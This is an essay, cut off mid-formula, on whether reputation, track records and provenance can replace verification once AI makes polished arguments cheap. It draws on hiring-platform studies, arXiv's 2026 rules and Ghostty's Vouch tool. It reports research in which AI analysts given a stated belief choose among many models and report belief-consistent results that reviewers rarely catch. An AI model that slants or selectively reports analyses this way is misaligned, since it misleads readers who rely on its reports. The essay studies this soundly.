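# Reputation systems as a substitute for verification when arguments become cheap

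## What arguments, reputations and records tell us about a claim

A reputation system is any arrangement by which a community gathers and shares beliefs about how reliable its members are. Examples include seller ratings in online markets, journal rankings, letters of reference and small-town gossip. People rely on such systems when they cannot check things for themselves. For a long time they could also judge a writer partly by the writing, because a good argument took knowledge and effort to produce. Language models, the AI systems that generate text, have made polished arguments almost effortless to produce. Readers, employers, scientific journals and software projects are now focusing more on who is speaking, and it is an open question whether that helps a community find the truth.

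Suppose a town councillor with no training in statistics wants to know whether immigration erodes public support for the welfare state. She receives two well-written reports that apply standard methods to the same international survey. One concludes that immigration lowers support, and the other concludes that it raises support.

The councillor is invented, but reports like these exist. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave the survey to AI agents, programs in which a language model writes and runs its own code. They also gave each agent a short paragraph stating a belief for or against immigration. Nobody told the agents to cheat. Each one fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and chose one to report. The two groups got nearly identical results in the first round. The gap between them grew as they tried more models, and grew again when they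 chose which one to report. It appeared even when the researchers scrambled the data to remove any connection between immigration and welfare attitudes.

The agents wrote 160 reports on four such questions, and each report took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of them. Human reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics judged a sample of 40, with three reviewers per report, and for 78% of these a majority found no major error. The human reviewers agreed only weakly, and they worked from the kind of summary that a published article contains. The result is therefore better evidence of what a reader such as the councillor can detect in a finished report than of whether the analyses were right.

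Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, found a similar spread in nearly 5,000 runs on three other datasets, but telling the AI analyst that a hypothesis was plausible or implausible moved its conclusions only modestly. Instructions that encouraged it to look for support had a much larger effect. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between the most sceptical and the most eager analysts. Whether or not stating a belief is enough to sway the analyst, someone who wants a particular answer can make it much more likely by telling the analyst to look for support.

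### Why readers depend on others

Advising the councillor to study the matter herself fails as a general rule because nobody can study everything they need to form a belief about. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig says he believes, without having the evidence, that smoking causes lung cancer, that his car stalls because the carburettor needs rebuilding, and that nuclear power plants are not safe enough. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of his beliefs, but not for all of them, and for some, such as those about relativity physics, he suspects he lacks the mathematical ability.

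Hardwig considers a case in which person A has evidence for a claim and person B has none, but B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons. He argues that B's belief in the claim is then rational, even if B could not follow A's evidence. Anyone who denies this, he points out, must accept that people become less rational as their culture learns more.

Experts are in the same position. Hardwig's example is a 1983 physics article with 99 authors. Roughly 50 physicists spent about 50 person-years collecting the data, and five groups then divided up the analysis. Many of the authors could not have explained how a given number in the article was obtained. Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, applies the point to AI, noting that a reader who trusts everything absorbs the errors, while checking everything repeats the labour that the help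 was supposed to save.

Deference works when the experts agree. Hardwig grants that when they disagree, the layperson has no method for deciding between them. Ranking the experts may help, but the best of them sometimes disagree too, and the layperson must then suspend belief or form one by an admittedly nonrational route. This is little help to the councillor with two conflicting reports.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

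Alvin Goldman's *Experts* (2001) starts from this hard case. Goldman agrees that a novice usually lacks the expert's reasons, but says she may have her own reasons for thinking that one expert has better grounds than the other. He lists five places to look for them: the arguments the experts give, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of the two by people qualified to judge them, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

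A novice can learn less from experts' arguments than she might expect. Goldman separates esoteric statements, whose truth only specialists can judge, from exoteric ones, which outsiders can judge too, and most of the steps in an expert's argument are esoteric. A novice can still watch how two experts respond to each other. If one answers every objection and the other leaves objections unanswered, she may reasonably infer that the first knows more. Goldman is warier of quickness and smoothness, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can display both without the knowledge. Language models are also fluent, which gives, in the words of *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026), "a powerful impression of professional authority". They can also draft a reply to every objection in seconds, which weakens answering objections as a sign of knowledge, though Goldman trusted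 it more than smoothness.

Counting heads is the obvious next step, and here Goldman offers a small piece of probability. The weight of one expert's word is a ratio: how likely she is to assert the claim if it is true, divided by how likely she is to assert it if it is false. When a second expert, Y, agrees with the first, X, the joint weight is

weight of X's word × (chance that Y agrees with X if the claim is true ÷ chance that Y agrees with X if it is false).

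Suppose two experts, X and Y, work independently, and each is four times as likely to assert the claim when it is true. Their joint weight is 16, which moves a reader from 50% to 94% confidence. If Y simply repeats X, the weight stays at 4 and the reader reaches only 80%. Likewise, a thousand followers who only repeat a guru add no weight to the guru's own report. Goldman concludes that a small group of independent experts can outweigh a large group of dependent ones. David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea, but he rejects the general principle behind Goldman's argument and holds that the proof needs an illegitimate assumption. Even so, the case of pure copying is hard to dispute, and it is the case that matters for AI. If one person has one model write ten reports, with the same belief in the instructions each time,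 the ten together deserve roughly the weight of one.

Appraisal by other experts includes degrees, accreditations and posts. Goldman treats these as a form of agreement, since institutions certify people who have mastered the methods and accepted the facts that the certifiers consider fundamental. A credential is therefore about as reliable as the field that grants it. He cites Robyn Dawes's critique of the mental health profession, where many people hold credentials but, on Dawes's evidence, their expertise is doubtful.

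Interests are often the easiest thing for an outsider to discover. Goldman reports a 1999 comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Part of that gap may come from companies choosing to study their more promising drugs, but knowing the sponsor is still useful to a reader. A bias that a whole field shares is much harder to see, and so is a paragraph that sets out a belief in an AI agent's instructions, which the councillor never reads.

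Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best source of evidence about experts. Novices can use them even if they cannot judge the field's claims when they are made, because some claims become easy to check later. Only astronomers can now work out whether an eclipse will darken Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone in the street will be able to see. A novice who sees someone get such questions right again and again can infer that the person has real expertise without acquiring any. This can also give the novice reason to trust other people, because proven experts train others and can appraise them. Such records are often missing, though. Goldman gives the example of a juror, who has no chance to look up how often each expert witness has been right.

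Except for the arguments, all of these sources concern the speaker. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* presents the same choice, between assessing the issue and assessing the testifiers, and gives a novice an extremely poor chance of settling the issue herself.

### Six terms and one report

Several words in this debate are easily confused. Suppose a sociologist named Lind signs the report that finds lower support for welfare.

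| Term | Meaning | In Lind's case |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking a claim itself, by proof, data, experiment or replication, whoever made it | A statistician reruns the code and tries other reasonable models on the survey |
| Testimony | A claim that people accept because someone who must answer for it asserted it | The councillor believes the finding because Lind put her name to it |
| Reputation | What a community believes about how reliable a source is, earned or not | Other sociologists consider Lind careful |
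| Track record | A source's past claims set against what turned out to be true | Of 20 earlier predictions by Lind, 14 came true |
| Credential | An institution's certificate of competence, such as a degree, a post or a publication | Lind has a doctorate and a university chair |
| Provenance | The recorded origin and editing history of a piece of content | A log shows that an AI agent drafted the report and Lind rewrote two paragraphs |

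Any of these can be sound while another fails. Lind may have a good reputation despite a poor record. Goldman calls someone who is widely believed to be an expert, rightly or wrongly, a reputational expert, and Jarczewski (2025), in *Wiser Together*, likewise treats reputation as fallible second-hand evidence. The provenance log may be complete even though the finding is false. An anonymous author with no credentials may publish a proof that anyone competent can verify. Verification can also be more or less thorough. If the statistician only reruns Lind's code, she will get Lind's number but learn nothing about the other 99 models that an agent may have fitted and left out.

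### What polish used to be worth

Economists have an explanation for why good writing carried information about its author. Michael Spence, in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), asked how an employer can tell able applicants from less able ones before hiring them. His answer was the costly signal, a sign of quality that is informative because able people can produce it more easily than less able people can.

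His example has two groups of workers, one worth 1 each to the employer and the other worth 2. Education makes neither group more productive, but it costs the weaker group 1 per unit and the stronger group half that. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else. A weaker worker who bought 1.5 units would keep 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, less than the 1 available without it, so she doesn't buy it. A stronger worker would keep 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, so she does. The rule sorts workers correctly, and the employer's experience confirms it. Any threshold between 1 and 2 units would do the same.

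If a machine makes the signal ten times cheaper for both groups, the old bar stops working, because everyone can clear it at a profit. The employer can separate the groups again by raising the bar to somewhere between 10 and 20 units, as long as the signal can go that high. If the machine also removes the difference in cost between the groups, no bar can separate them. Spence shows that the requirement can persist even then. Everyone keeps paying for the signal because going without it would cost more, and the employer learns nothing from it.

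AI writing tools can weaken written argument as evidence for a claim in two ways. Readers can't compensate by asking for ten times more polish, because prose can only get so good. The tools also give the most help to people who had the least to say or the least skill in saying it. There is some evidence of this change in hiring, where *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) found that effort stopped predicting the quality of applications written with an AI tool. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (2026) derives a similar danger for journals whose reviewers reward polish.

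Invented but plausible figures illustrate the size of the loss. Of 1,000 authors, 300 are sound, meaning that they know their subject and argue honestly. Before the machine, 80% of the sound authors and 20% of the unsound ones can produce a polished argument. That makes 240 sound and 140 unsound authors, so polish raises a reader's estimate that an author is sound from 30% to 63%. Afterwards the shares are 95% and 85%, which makes 285 sound and 595 unsound authors, and polish raises her estimate only to 32%.

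How much polish tells a reader depends on the ratio between the two shares, which falls from 4 to about 1.1. Clumsy writing remains informative, since an author without polish has only about a 12% chance of being sound, but only 120 of the 1,000 authors still write that way. These figures also assume that the mix of authors stays the same. If easier writing draws in enough new unsound authors to halve the sound share to 15%, an author with a polished argument has about a 16% chance of being sound. The calculation applies to readers who can see the polish but can't judge the substance, which describes most readers on most subjects. A specialist who can test the steps loses much less, apart from the time it takes to get through more submissions.

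Spence noted in passing that signalling costs play the same role for job seekers as a reputation for reliable signals does for people who appear in a market often. When polished writing stops counting in an author's favour, established authors can still rely on their reputations, but newcomers lose the main signal they had.

If a good argument no longer tells most readers much about its author, they need another way to judge claims, and people have proposed four. The first is to trust the source, accepting claims from people and institutions that have good standing and will answer for what they assert. The second is to check the claim itself, regardless of who made it, and to automate as much of the checking as possible. The third is to score the record, weighting a source mainly by how its past claims turned out and giving little weight to general esteem. The fourth is to certify the origin,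 attaching to each text, image or dataset a tamper-resistant account of who or what produced it and who changed it afterwards.

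## What employers, journals and software projects did when polished text became cheap

Supporters of all four answers can draw on much of the same evidence. The most detailed evidence comes from hiring, because online job platforms record every application and what the employer did next. Economists can therefore compare the same market before and after an AI writing tool arrived.

### Cover letters on Freelancer.com

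Freelancer.com is a marketplace for short remote jobs, such as building a website. An employer posts a job, and workers bid on it with a price and a short letter. The platform ranks the bids by a reputation score based on the number and quality of each worker's past reviews. The employer can message some of the bidders, which researchers call a callback, and hire one. Afterwards the worker and the employer rate each other.

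On 19 April 2023 the platform launched, without advance notice, a button that wrote a cover letter tailored to the job post. Only workers on certain paid plans had the button, and employers could not see who used it. Cui, Dias and Ye (2026), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied 5.8 million bids on about 114,000 jobs in web programming and internet marketing between January and September 2023. They scored each letter by how closely its wording matched the job post, giving more weight to unusual words. Before the launch, workers whose letters scored one standard deviation higher (roughly the typical distance of a letter from the average) had a 17% better chance of getting the job.

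Cui and colleagues followed 18,248 workers through the launch and compared those who had access to the tool with those who didn't. Access made letters more tailored, by 0.16 standard deviations on average. Many workers with access rarely used the tool, and the estimated effect of using it is much larger, about 1.3 standard deviations. Workers who had written generic letters before gained the most, so the letters of strong and weak writers became more alike. Workers with access also seemed to get about 5% more callbacks, but that result did not hold up in the researchers' robustness checks. OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month before the launch, so the comparison also assumes that any difference in GPT-4's effect on the two groups had already settled.

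The evidence on how employers responded comes from comparing all the bids before and after the platform launched its tool. After the launch, the link between a letter's tailoring and callbacks fell by 52%, and the link between tailoring and job offers fell to about zero, while the link between a worker's reputation score and callbacks grew by 22%. The change reached every employer at once, so this comparison cannot separate the tool's effect from that of ChatGPT or anything else that happened in 2023. The timing does fit the tool, since the drop in the link between tailoring and callbacks appeared in the first month and lasted. The drop was also larger among employers who had recently hired on the platform (51%) than among the others (29%), which would fit with experienced employers noticing sooner that letters had changed.

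Employers also discounted letters written without the tool. The link between tailoring and callbacks fell by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for the others. Some of the others were probably written with ChatGPT, but people who still wrote their own letters seem to have lost part of the benefit of doing so.

The 22% rise needs more caution than the 52% fall. It appears only for callbacks, and reputation's weight in the final hiring choice did not detectably change. The platform also lists bids in order of reputation score, so the rise could come from employers who trusted reputations more or from employers who got tired of similar letters and stopped reading sooner. Reputation gains influence either way, but in the second case employers have not decided that it is the better guide.

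Cui and colleagues found no change in the share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or a completed project, or in the prices workers asked or received. They think work histories partly took the place of letters. Tailoring may also have mattered little before the launch, when it explained less than 0.03% of the variation in callbacks, although any single trait explains little when employers pass over most bids. The totals can't show whether the best candidates got the jobs, because a market can fill the same number of jobs at the same pay with different people. The data also cover only about five months after the launch, on a platform with plentiful reviews and a cap on monthly bids. The researchers predict more harm where reviews are scarce, as in college admissions or a first job.

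Some of the old signal survived in the AI letters. Workers submitted more than three quarters of them within a minute of generating them. When the same worker spent about three minutes longer on editing, the chance of a job offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, against an average of 0.44%. Workers may have edited more for the jobs that suited them best, so the editing itself may explain only part of the difference.

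### Simulating a market where letters mean nothing

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert studied about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications on the same platform over a longer period, from January 2021 to July 2024. They graded the letters with a language model that answered nine questions about each one, such as whether the worker had understood the goal of the task. Questions about the specific job counted double. Employers have little time to read letters this closely. Galdin says in Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* that employers receive around 60 applications within a few minutes.

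Galdin and Silbert then measured the value employers placed on better letters and reputation scores in dollars, as the price cut that would help a worker as much. Before ChatGPT, a letter one standard deviation better was worth a price cut of $25.67, and by the spring and summer of 2024 it was worth $14.85. Over the same period, the value of a reputation score one standard deviation better rose from $27.96 to $46.24. These estimates come from real hiring decisions, for jobs that paid between $30 and $250. They point the same way as the results of Cui and colleagues, though Galdin and Silbert used a different measure of letter quality and a later end date.

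Before ChatGPT, workers who spent longer on an application wrote better letters, and hired workers who had spent longer were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Letters were therefore an indirect measure of effort. After ChatGPT, a better letter no longer predicted a five-star job, and among letters written with the platform's tool, more time spent was associated with a lower grade. Reputation scores still predicted five-star jobs in 2024, which suggests that employers had some reason to rely on them. However, the later sample contains only 1,659 hired workers, and a five-star rating is the same kind of judgment that goes into a reputation score. A worker who is pleasant to deal with could do well on both without doing better work.

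None of this shows how able the hired workers were, so Galdin and Silbert estimated it with a model of the market before ChatGPT, in which letters work as Spence's costly signals. They used the prices workers asked and the time they spent to infer each worker's likely ability and the lowest pay each would accept. They used employers' choices to infer how much employers value ability. Then they removed the letters from the model, kept everything else the same, and computed who would get the jobs.

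Without letters, employers in the simulated market hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Employers gave more weight to price, and abler workers tended to need higher pay. Reputation did not make up for the missing letters, because all the traits that employers could see, including reputation, country and speed of application, explained only about 3% of the estimated differences in ability.

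The table sets these predictions beside what Cui and colleagues observed in the months after the launch.

| | Observed, April to September 2023 | Simulated, with letters carrying no information |
|---|---|---|
| Share of jobs filled | No visible change | Down 1.5% |
| Average winning price | No visible change | Down 5% |
| Hiring of the ablest fifth | No data on ability | Down 19% |
| Hiring of the least able fifth | No data on ability | Up 14% |

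The effect may well be smaller in the real market, because the simulation assumes that letters are worthless, while employers in 2024 still gave them some weight. The estimates of ability also depend on how long workers spent on applications, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT. If that time is a poor guide to ability, the 19% and 14% figures are unreliable too. The 3% figure needs the same caution, but it matters most for reputation systems. If it is roughly right, employers can learn something useful from reputation scores, but not what they used to learn from letters.

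In the simulation, employers hired weaker workers but paid them less, so their gains and losses almost cancelled out. Workers as a group lost about 4% of what the market had been worth to them. Employers in that position would have little reason to pay for a better way of telling workers apart.

### How well evaluators recognise expertise

An experiment can measure what Galdin and Silbert had to infer, because the researchers can know beforehand who has expertise. For *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026) recruited 343 writers in 2023. Some were job candidates with experience in either data science or management consulting, and the others were entrepreneurs with experience in either retail or education. Each wrote pitches for the field they knew and the one they didn't, first alone and then with ChatGPT allowed. Another 801 people with hiring or investing experience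 each read eight pitches and estimated the chance that the writer had experience in the field. The researchers told them which pitches ChatGPT might have helped with.

According to the abstract, access to ChatGPT lowered screening accuracy by 4% to 9%, but the size of the drop depends heavily on the measure. Evaluators' uncertainty rose by about 4%. The logarithm of their squared error (the square of the gap between an evaluator's estimate and the truth) rose by about 9%. The average squared error rose only from 0.304 to 0.307, a difference that chance could easily produce.

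An evaluator who ignored the pitches and always answered 50% would have scored 0.25, better than the evaluators scored even when no writer had ChatGPT. The evaluators did give somewhat higher ratings to writers with real experience, so the pitches held some information, but they were too confident in their judgments. With ChatGPT available, the share of judgments that were nearly correct fell from 22% to 19%, and the share that were badly wrong also fell, from 17% to 16%. The experiment is therefore good evidence that readers become less sure when AI may have helped the writer, but weaker evidence that they make worse decisions.

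Evaluators also said they would pay more for additional information, about $39 instead of $37 per pitch. This was a background check for job candidates and market research for start-ups. In a later survey, people judging job candidates most often wanted an interview. Checking the person or the idea in these ways is closer to verification than to trusting a general reputation.

ChatGPT seems to have helped evaluators screen writers from countries where English is not the main language. In this group, it improved the pitches of people with real experience more than those of people without it. Screening became more accurate on one measure, and a second measure also improved, but not by a statistically significant amount. Among writers from English-speaking countries, inexperienced people gained more. AI writing tools can therefore help knowledgeable people most when they struggle to express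 what they know in English.

*Labor market signals* (2026) also found that AI improved the weakest applicants' letters most. These improvements did not lead to more interview invitations, because they were in standard passages that recruiters care little about. When recruiters learned that applicants were using AI, they valued good letters written without it more highly.

### Complex writing and publication in science

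In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review, from January 2018 to June 2024. The preprints came from arXiv (physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science and law). To find papers written with AI help, the researchers compared the words in each abstract with those in older, human-written abstracts and in versions of those older abstracts rewritten by a language model.

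The researchers then measured how complex the writing was in preprints posted from 2023 onwards, using sentence length and syllables per word. As a rough measure of quality, they recorded whether each preprint had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. More complex writing went with a better chance of publication among papers without signs of AI, but a worse chance among papers with them. The pattern held in all three archives. It also appeared in 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference, where the researchers could use reviewers' scores instead of eventual publication.

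The reversal shows that complex prose can hide weak research, but a reader can't easily apply this to a single paper, because the meaning of complex prose depends on whether AI helped write it. The researchers also point out several limits. Their detector reads only abstracts, and it almost certainly misses authors who edited the AI's text heavily. The flagged papers therefore probably over-represent authors who left the output alone, so some of the reversal may reflect careless authors rather than AI itself. The study didn't assign AI tools at random, so it shows an association but not that AI caused it. The data stop in June 2024, before much stronger models arrived.

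After their first paper with signs of AI, researchers also posted 36% more papers on arXiv, 53% more on bioRxiv and 60% more on SSRN than similar colleagues. The increases were largest for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, ranging from 43% to 89% depending on the archive. Many of those authors write in a second language, so part of the increase may be sound work that used to take too much effort to write up.

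Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors and reviewers who can no longer judge papers by their writing may fall back on an author's pedigree and institution. That would undo some of the gains for authors outside the established centres. This is a prediction, unlike the Freelancer.com findings, because they did not measure what editors do. They also suggest that AI reviewers could check claims and flag inconsistent methods, but leave open whether this would work.

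### arXiv asks who the author is

arXiv doesn't put papers through peer review, though moderators can reject submissions that don't belong there. In 2026 it changed its rules on authors twice. Until January, a first submission needed only an email address from a reputable university or research institute. Since 21 January, a first-time author has needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in the same field. Library Learning Space (2026) reports the reason given by Ralph Wijers, the astronomer who chairs arXiv's editorial council: a rising tide of fraudulent submissions, a large fraction of them made with AI. The report does not put a number on that fraction.

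To get an endorsement, the newcomer obtains a six-character code and sends it to someone who has posted enough papers in the field in recent years. The endorser enters the code on a form and answers yes or no. arXiv asks endorsers to know the applicant or to look at the paper, and to refuse people who don't know the basic facts of the field. It does not ask them to check whether the paper is correct. According to *Math Endorsement*, mathematicians may qualify automatically if they have an institutional email address and have claimed a paper that a co-author submitted to arXiv.

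arXiv's endorsement system is a form of vouching, in which an established member answers for a newcomer. The endorser risks little. arXiv can suspend a person's right to endorse, but it keeps endorsements private, so letting in a bad author doesn't hurt the endorser's reputation with readers.

The second rule punishes authors after the fact. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors whose papers contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check what a language model had produced. His reason, quoted by FlowingData (2026), was that "we can't trust anything in the paper". Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, lists the examples given. An author might cite works that don't exist, forget to delete a chatbot's remarks to its user, or publish a table of sample numbers that the chatbot had said to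 overwrite. Once the year is over, authors must get each new paper accepted by a peer-reviewed venue before they can post it on arXiv. Tay also notes that Dietterich announced the rule in a thread on X, not on a formal arXiv page, though Dietterich explained it to *Nature* as well. In July, arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, described the same threshold to CERN Courier (2026).

The ban combines two of the four answers. The evidence comes from verification, since anyone can check in a minute whether a reference exists. arXiv then reasons about the source, treating one false reference as a reason to distrust the rest of the paper and, for a year, everything else by its authors. This makes sense if people who leave in one obvious error have usually failed to check the rest, which is plausible, though the announcement offers no data on it.

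The rule mainly catches careless authors. The Next Web points out that it will miss those who use a model to write fluent but mistaken claims or to fabricate data. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research-integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that anyone could enforce it at scale. The rule may also catch fewer people over time even if papers get no better, because stronger models invent fewer references and authors can check their references with a program before submitting.

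### Vouch and the open-source maintainers

Software projects have the same problem with code. Anyone can read an open-source project's code and propose changes, usually through a pull request, which a maintainer reviews before adding the change. AI coding tools have made it easy to write a plausible change, but each one still takes a maintainer time to review.

In February 2026 Mitchell Hashimoto, a co-founder of the software company HashiCorp, released a tool called Vouch, which closes parts of a project to people whom nobody has vouched for. Hashimoto uses it for Ghostty, a terminal program (a window for typing commands to a computer) that he created. In Ghostty it works like this:

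1. A newcomer opens a discussion and explains briefly, in their own words, what they want to change and why.
2. If a maintainer approves, the maintainer replies with a short command, and a script adds the newcomer's username to a text file in the project.
3. When someone opens a pull request, another script looks for their username in the file and closes the request if it isn't there.
4. If someone keeps sending poor work, a maintainer can denounce them. The file then marks their username, and the script closes whatever they send afterwards.

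Each project decides who may vouch and which activities require a vouch. A project can also read the lists of other projects it trusts, so a vouch or a denunciation in one project also counts in others. This saves work but also spreads mistakes. If ten projects import one maintainer's list, a newcomer who appears on all ten has still convinced only one person, as with Goldman's guru and the followers who repeat him.

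Maintainers who use Vouch rely on reputation to decide whose code to review, but they still review it. Freelancer.com's ranking similarly determines which bids an employer sees first. Using reputation this way is less risky than accepting a claim because of who made it, since reviewers can still reject a bad change from a trusted contributor. The drawback is that good changes from strangers go unreviewed.

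The first step is the weak point. Ghostty asks newcomers to describe their plans in their own words because a maintainer can learn something from how a person explains a change. But language models can write this short piece of persuasion as easily as a cover letter. A maintainer who looks at the newcomer's earlier work instead has to consider whether that history is real.

Ghostty's adoption of the system shows that at least one maintainer considered the problem serious enough to restrict contributions that had been open to anyone, and Hashimoto presented the system as an experiment. A fall in the number of bad pull requests would be weak evidence that it works, because closing most requests from strangers would reduce the number of bad ones even if most of those requests were good. Maintainers could get better evidence by reopening a random sample of the closed requests and reviewing the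 code without seeing who wrote it.

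## The case for trusting the source

Employers, arXiv and Ghostty's maintainers began to look harder at the author because reading everything took too long or told them too little. Some writers go further and hold that on many subjects people should rely on trustworthy sources even when they have plenty of time to read the arguments. In its strongest form, their case has four premises:

1. On a subject she has not studied, a person finds many false arguments as convincing as true ones.
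2. If so, finding an argument convincing gives her little reason to accept it.
3. Where the people who have studied the subject largely agree, they are right more often than she would be if she worked it out herself.
4. She can find out who those people are, because her community already has beliefs about who is reliable.

It follows that she should take the experts' view and keep it, even after she meets an argument against it that she cannot answer.

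### When a convincing argument is no evidence

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019), the blogger Scott Alexander explains how he came to distrust his own sense of a good argument. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, a work of pseudohistory, and thought it obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals and could not believe he had fallen for it. The replies to the rebuttals convinced him again, and he changed his mind several more times. He stopped after reading other unorthodox historians, who all seemed to prove theories that contradicted one another. One traced the story of Noah's Flood to the loss of Atlantis, and another to a shift in the Earth's orbit. Alexander concluded that he could not judge arguments about ancient history, and he accepted what the professors said.

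His reasoning uses the same kind of ratio that measures how much a reader can learn from polish. Suppose a reader gives a fringe theory a 5% chance because nearly all historians reject it, and then reads a book that convinces her. If such books would convince her of 90% of true theories and 90% of false ones, she should stay at 5%. If they would convince her of only 45% of the false ones, she should move to about 10%. Even a reader with some ability to resist bad arguments should think the theory is probably wrong.

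False arguments may not convince novices as well as true ones do, because true claims usually have more and better evidence, and a novice might notice the difference. But someone who is free to lie can invent whatever evidence would persuade. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) considers both possibilities for AI chatbots and concludes that they can talk people both into and out of conspiracy theories. This only partly supports the claim that false arguments are as convincing as true ones, since a false argument can convince many people and still do worse than a true one.

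Alexander trusts his own reasoning on most questions and makes an exception only for notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, though he thinks less educated people should be warier. He defends doctors who ignore exciting new studies and wait for repeated trials and for organisations to sift the results, because so many medical studies turn out to be wrong. Their caution works only because other people do the testing and sifting. Alexander also sees a drawback to deferring. People who follow arguments wherever they lead are more likely to become homeopaths or terrorists, he writes, but only they can discover that something basic is wrong.

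### Why studying the question may not help

In *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?* (2005), the philosopher Michael Huemer doubts that a reader can do better by studying the question carefully. He imagines an ordinary person facing a public controversy, with no special evidence or exceptional intelligence, and compares three strategies. Under credulity, she finds out what most experts believe and believes it too. Under scepticism, she gives up on the question at once. Under critical thinking, she judges the evidence and arguments herself and gives no weight to who holds which view.

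When experts agree, a non-expert who thinks critically about the question may come to agree with them, which she could have done by simply trusting them. She may instead disagree, in which case she is probably wrong, or stay undecided and miss a belief that was probably true. When experts are divided, she may end up undecided, as she would have been if she had suspended judgment from the start, or she may form a belief on a question that better-placed people could not settle. Critical thinking therefore never does better than trusting experts when they agree and suspending judgment when they don't. On this reasoning, the councillor with two conflicting reports on immigration should leave the question open unless she finds that most specialists favour one answer.

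In an example from Huemer, combining the strategies changes how confident a reader should be but not which side she should take. One measuring device is right 80% of the time and another is right 60% of the time. If an expert is like the better device, the reader is like the worse one, and their errors are independent, the expert's opinion supports an answer by odds of 4 to 1 and hers by 1.5 to 1. When they agree, she can be 86% confident. When they disagree, she should still side with the expert, with 73% confidence. Huemer adds that people tend to give their own impressions too much weight, so in practice she may do worse by studying the question herself than by relying on the expert alone.

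He also poses a puzzle for professors who teach critical thinking. Suppose a sincere student who has passed the course studies a disputed question in moral philosophy and tells them the answer. Few professors would believe it on the student's word. If the method is too unreliable for them to accept its result, it is hard to see why the student should accept it.

Huemer allows exceptions for questions that have no experts, such as some personal decisions, and for subjects where a reader has good reason to think that the experts are too biased to use methods that she can use. It isn't enough that experts are sometimes biased, because ordinary people are too. He also considers the objection that most philosophers recommend critical thinking, so deferring to them would mean rejecting his thesis. He answers that he is addressing the experts, who have to judge the argument before anyone can defer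 to them.

Huemer's case is weakest in assuming that the reader already knows who the experts are. Ritola (2012), in *Critical Thinking is Epistemically Responsible*, replies that trusting authorities reasonably requires critical thinking. The reader has to work out who counts as an expert, whether the experts agree and whether something has distorted their judgment. This reply leaves most of Huemer's case intact, but it means the reader has to evaluate the source instead of the claim.

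*Bad Beliefs*, by the philosopher Neil Levy (2022), shows how much work it can take to study a claim. Levy came across an advertisement for a book by Rex Fleming, who has a doctorate in atmospheric science and has published in reputable journals. Fleming argues that carbon dioxide has no effect on global warming. Levy had followed climate science for more than a decade, but he could not understand Fleming's argument about radiation in the upper atmosphere, let alone answer it. He estimates that answering it would take him hundreds of hours, starting perhaps with a school mathematics textbook.

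Another philosopher, Quassim Cassam, holds that people who refuse to engage with such arguments lose their right to be confident. Levy thinks they are more likely to lose true beliefs by doing their own research. He says scientists often set awkward evidence aside too. When the physicist Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth and the Sun were too young for evolution to have happened, Darwin's supporters could not refute him, but they carried on, and later work in other fields proved them right. The same habit led doctors to dismiss the theory, later confirmed, that bacteria cause stomach ulcers.

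Levy considers a consensus reliable only after all the relevant disciplines have tested it for a long time, as they have with climate science. The early consensus on how governments should respond to COVID-19 had not met that standard. Even so, he thought nearly everyone would do better to defer to it, although the community might learn more if some people dissented.

### Doing the work once for everyone

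Deferring would still be hard work if every reader had to gather Goldman's five kinds of evidence herself, but Jarczewski argues that a community can spare her most of this. He builds on the philosopher Gloria Origgi's definition of reputation as "social information about the value of people, systems and processes that release information". Jarczewski treats reputation as second-order evidence, which is evidence about how good other evidence is. If someone has a question about medieval Catalan reliquaries, and his friends say that Thomas has a doctorate in art history and has answered such questions well, he has a reason to ask Thomas rather than someone else and to give weight to his answer, though he has not yet learned anything about reliquaries.

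Relying on reputation can save a lot of time. Suppose 1,000 people each need a reliable historian, and looking into the candidates takes ten hours per person. If they all do it, they spend 10,000 hours, but if ten of them do it and tell the others, they spend 100. However, a mistake by those ten then reaches everyone.

Jarczewski compares reputation to the signs in a metro system, without which even excellent lines and stations are hard to use. He argues that reputation can justify a belief only if the community has reasonably accurate information about its members and a way to revise a reputation when the person's record contradicts it. Even then, he does not claim that reputation always gives knowledge, and other evidence can override it.

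### How much checking a reputation can save

A community's way of revising reputations usually involves checking some claims. A small model shows how many. Suppose an author gains *g* by passing off an unsound claim. The community checks each claim with probability *q*, and if it catches the author, the author gets no gain and loses standing worth *L*. The author's expected gain from an unsound claim is

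(1 − *q*) × *g* − *q* × *L*.

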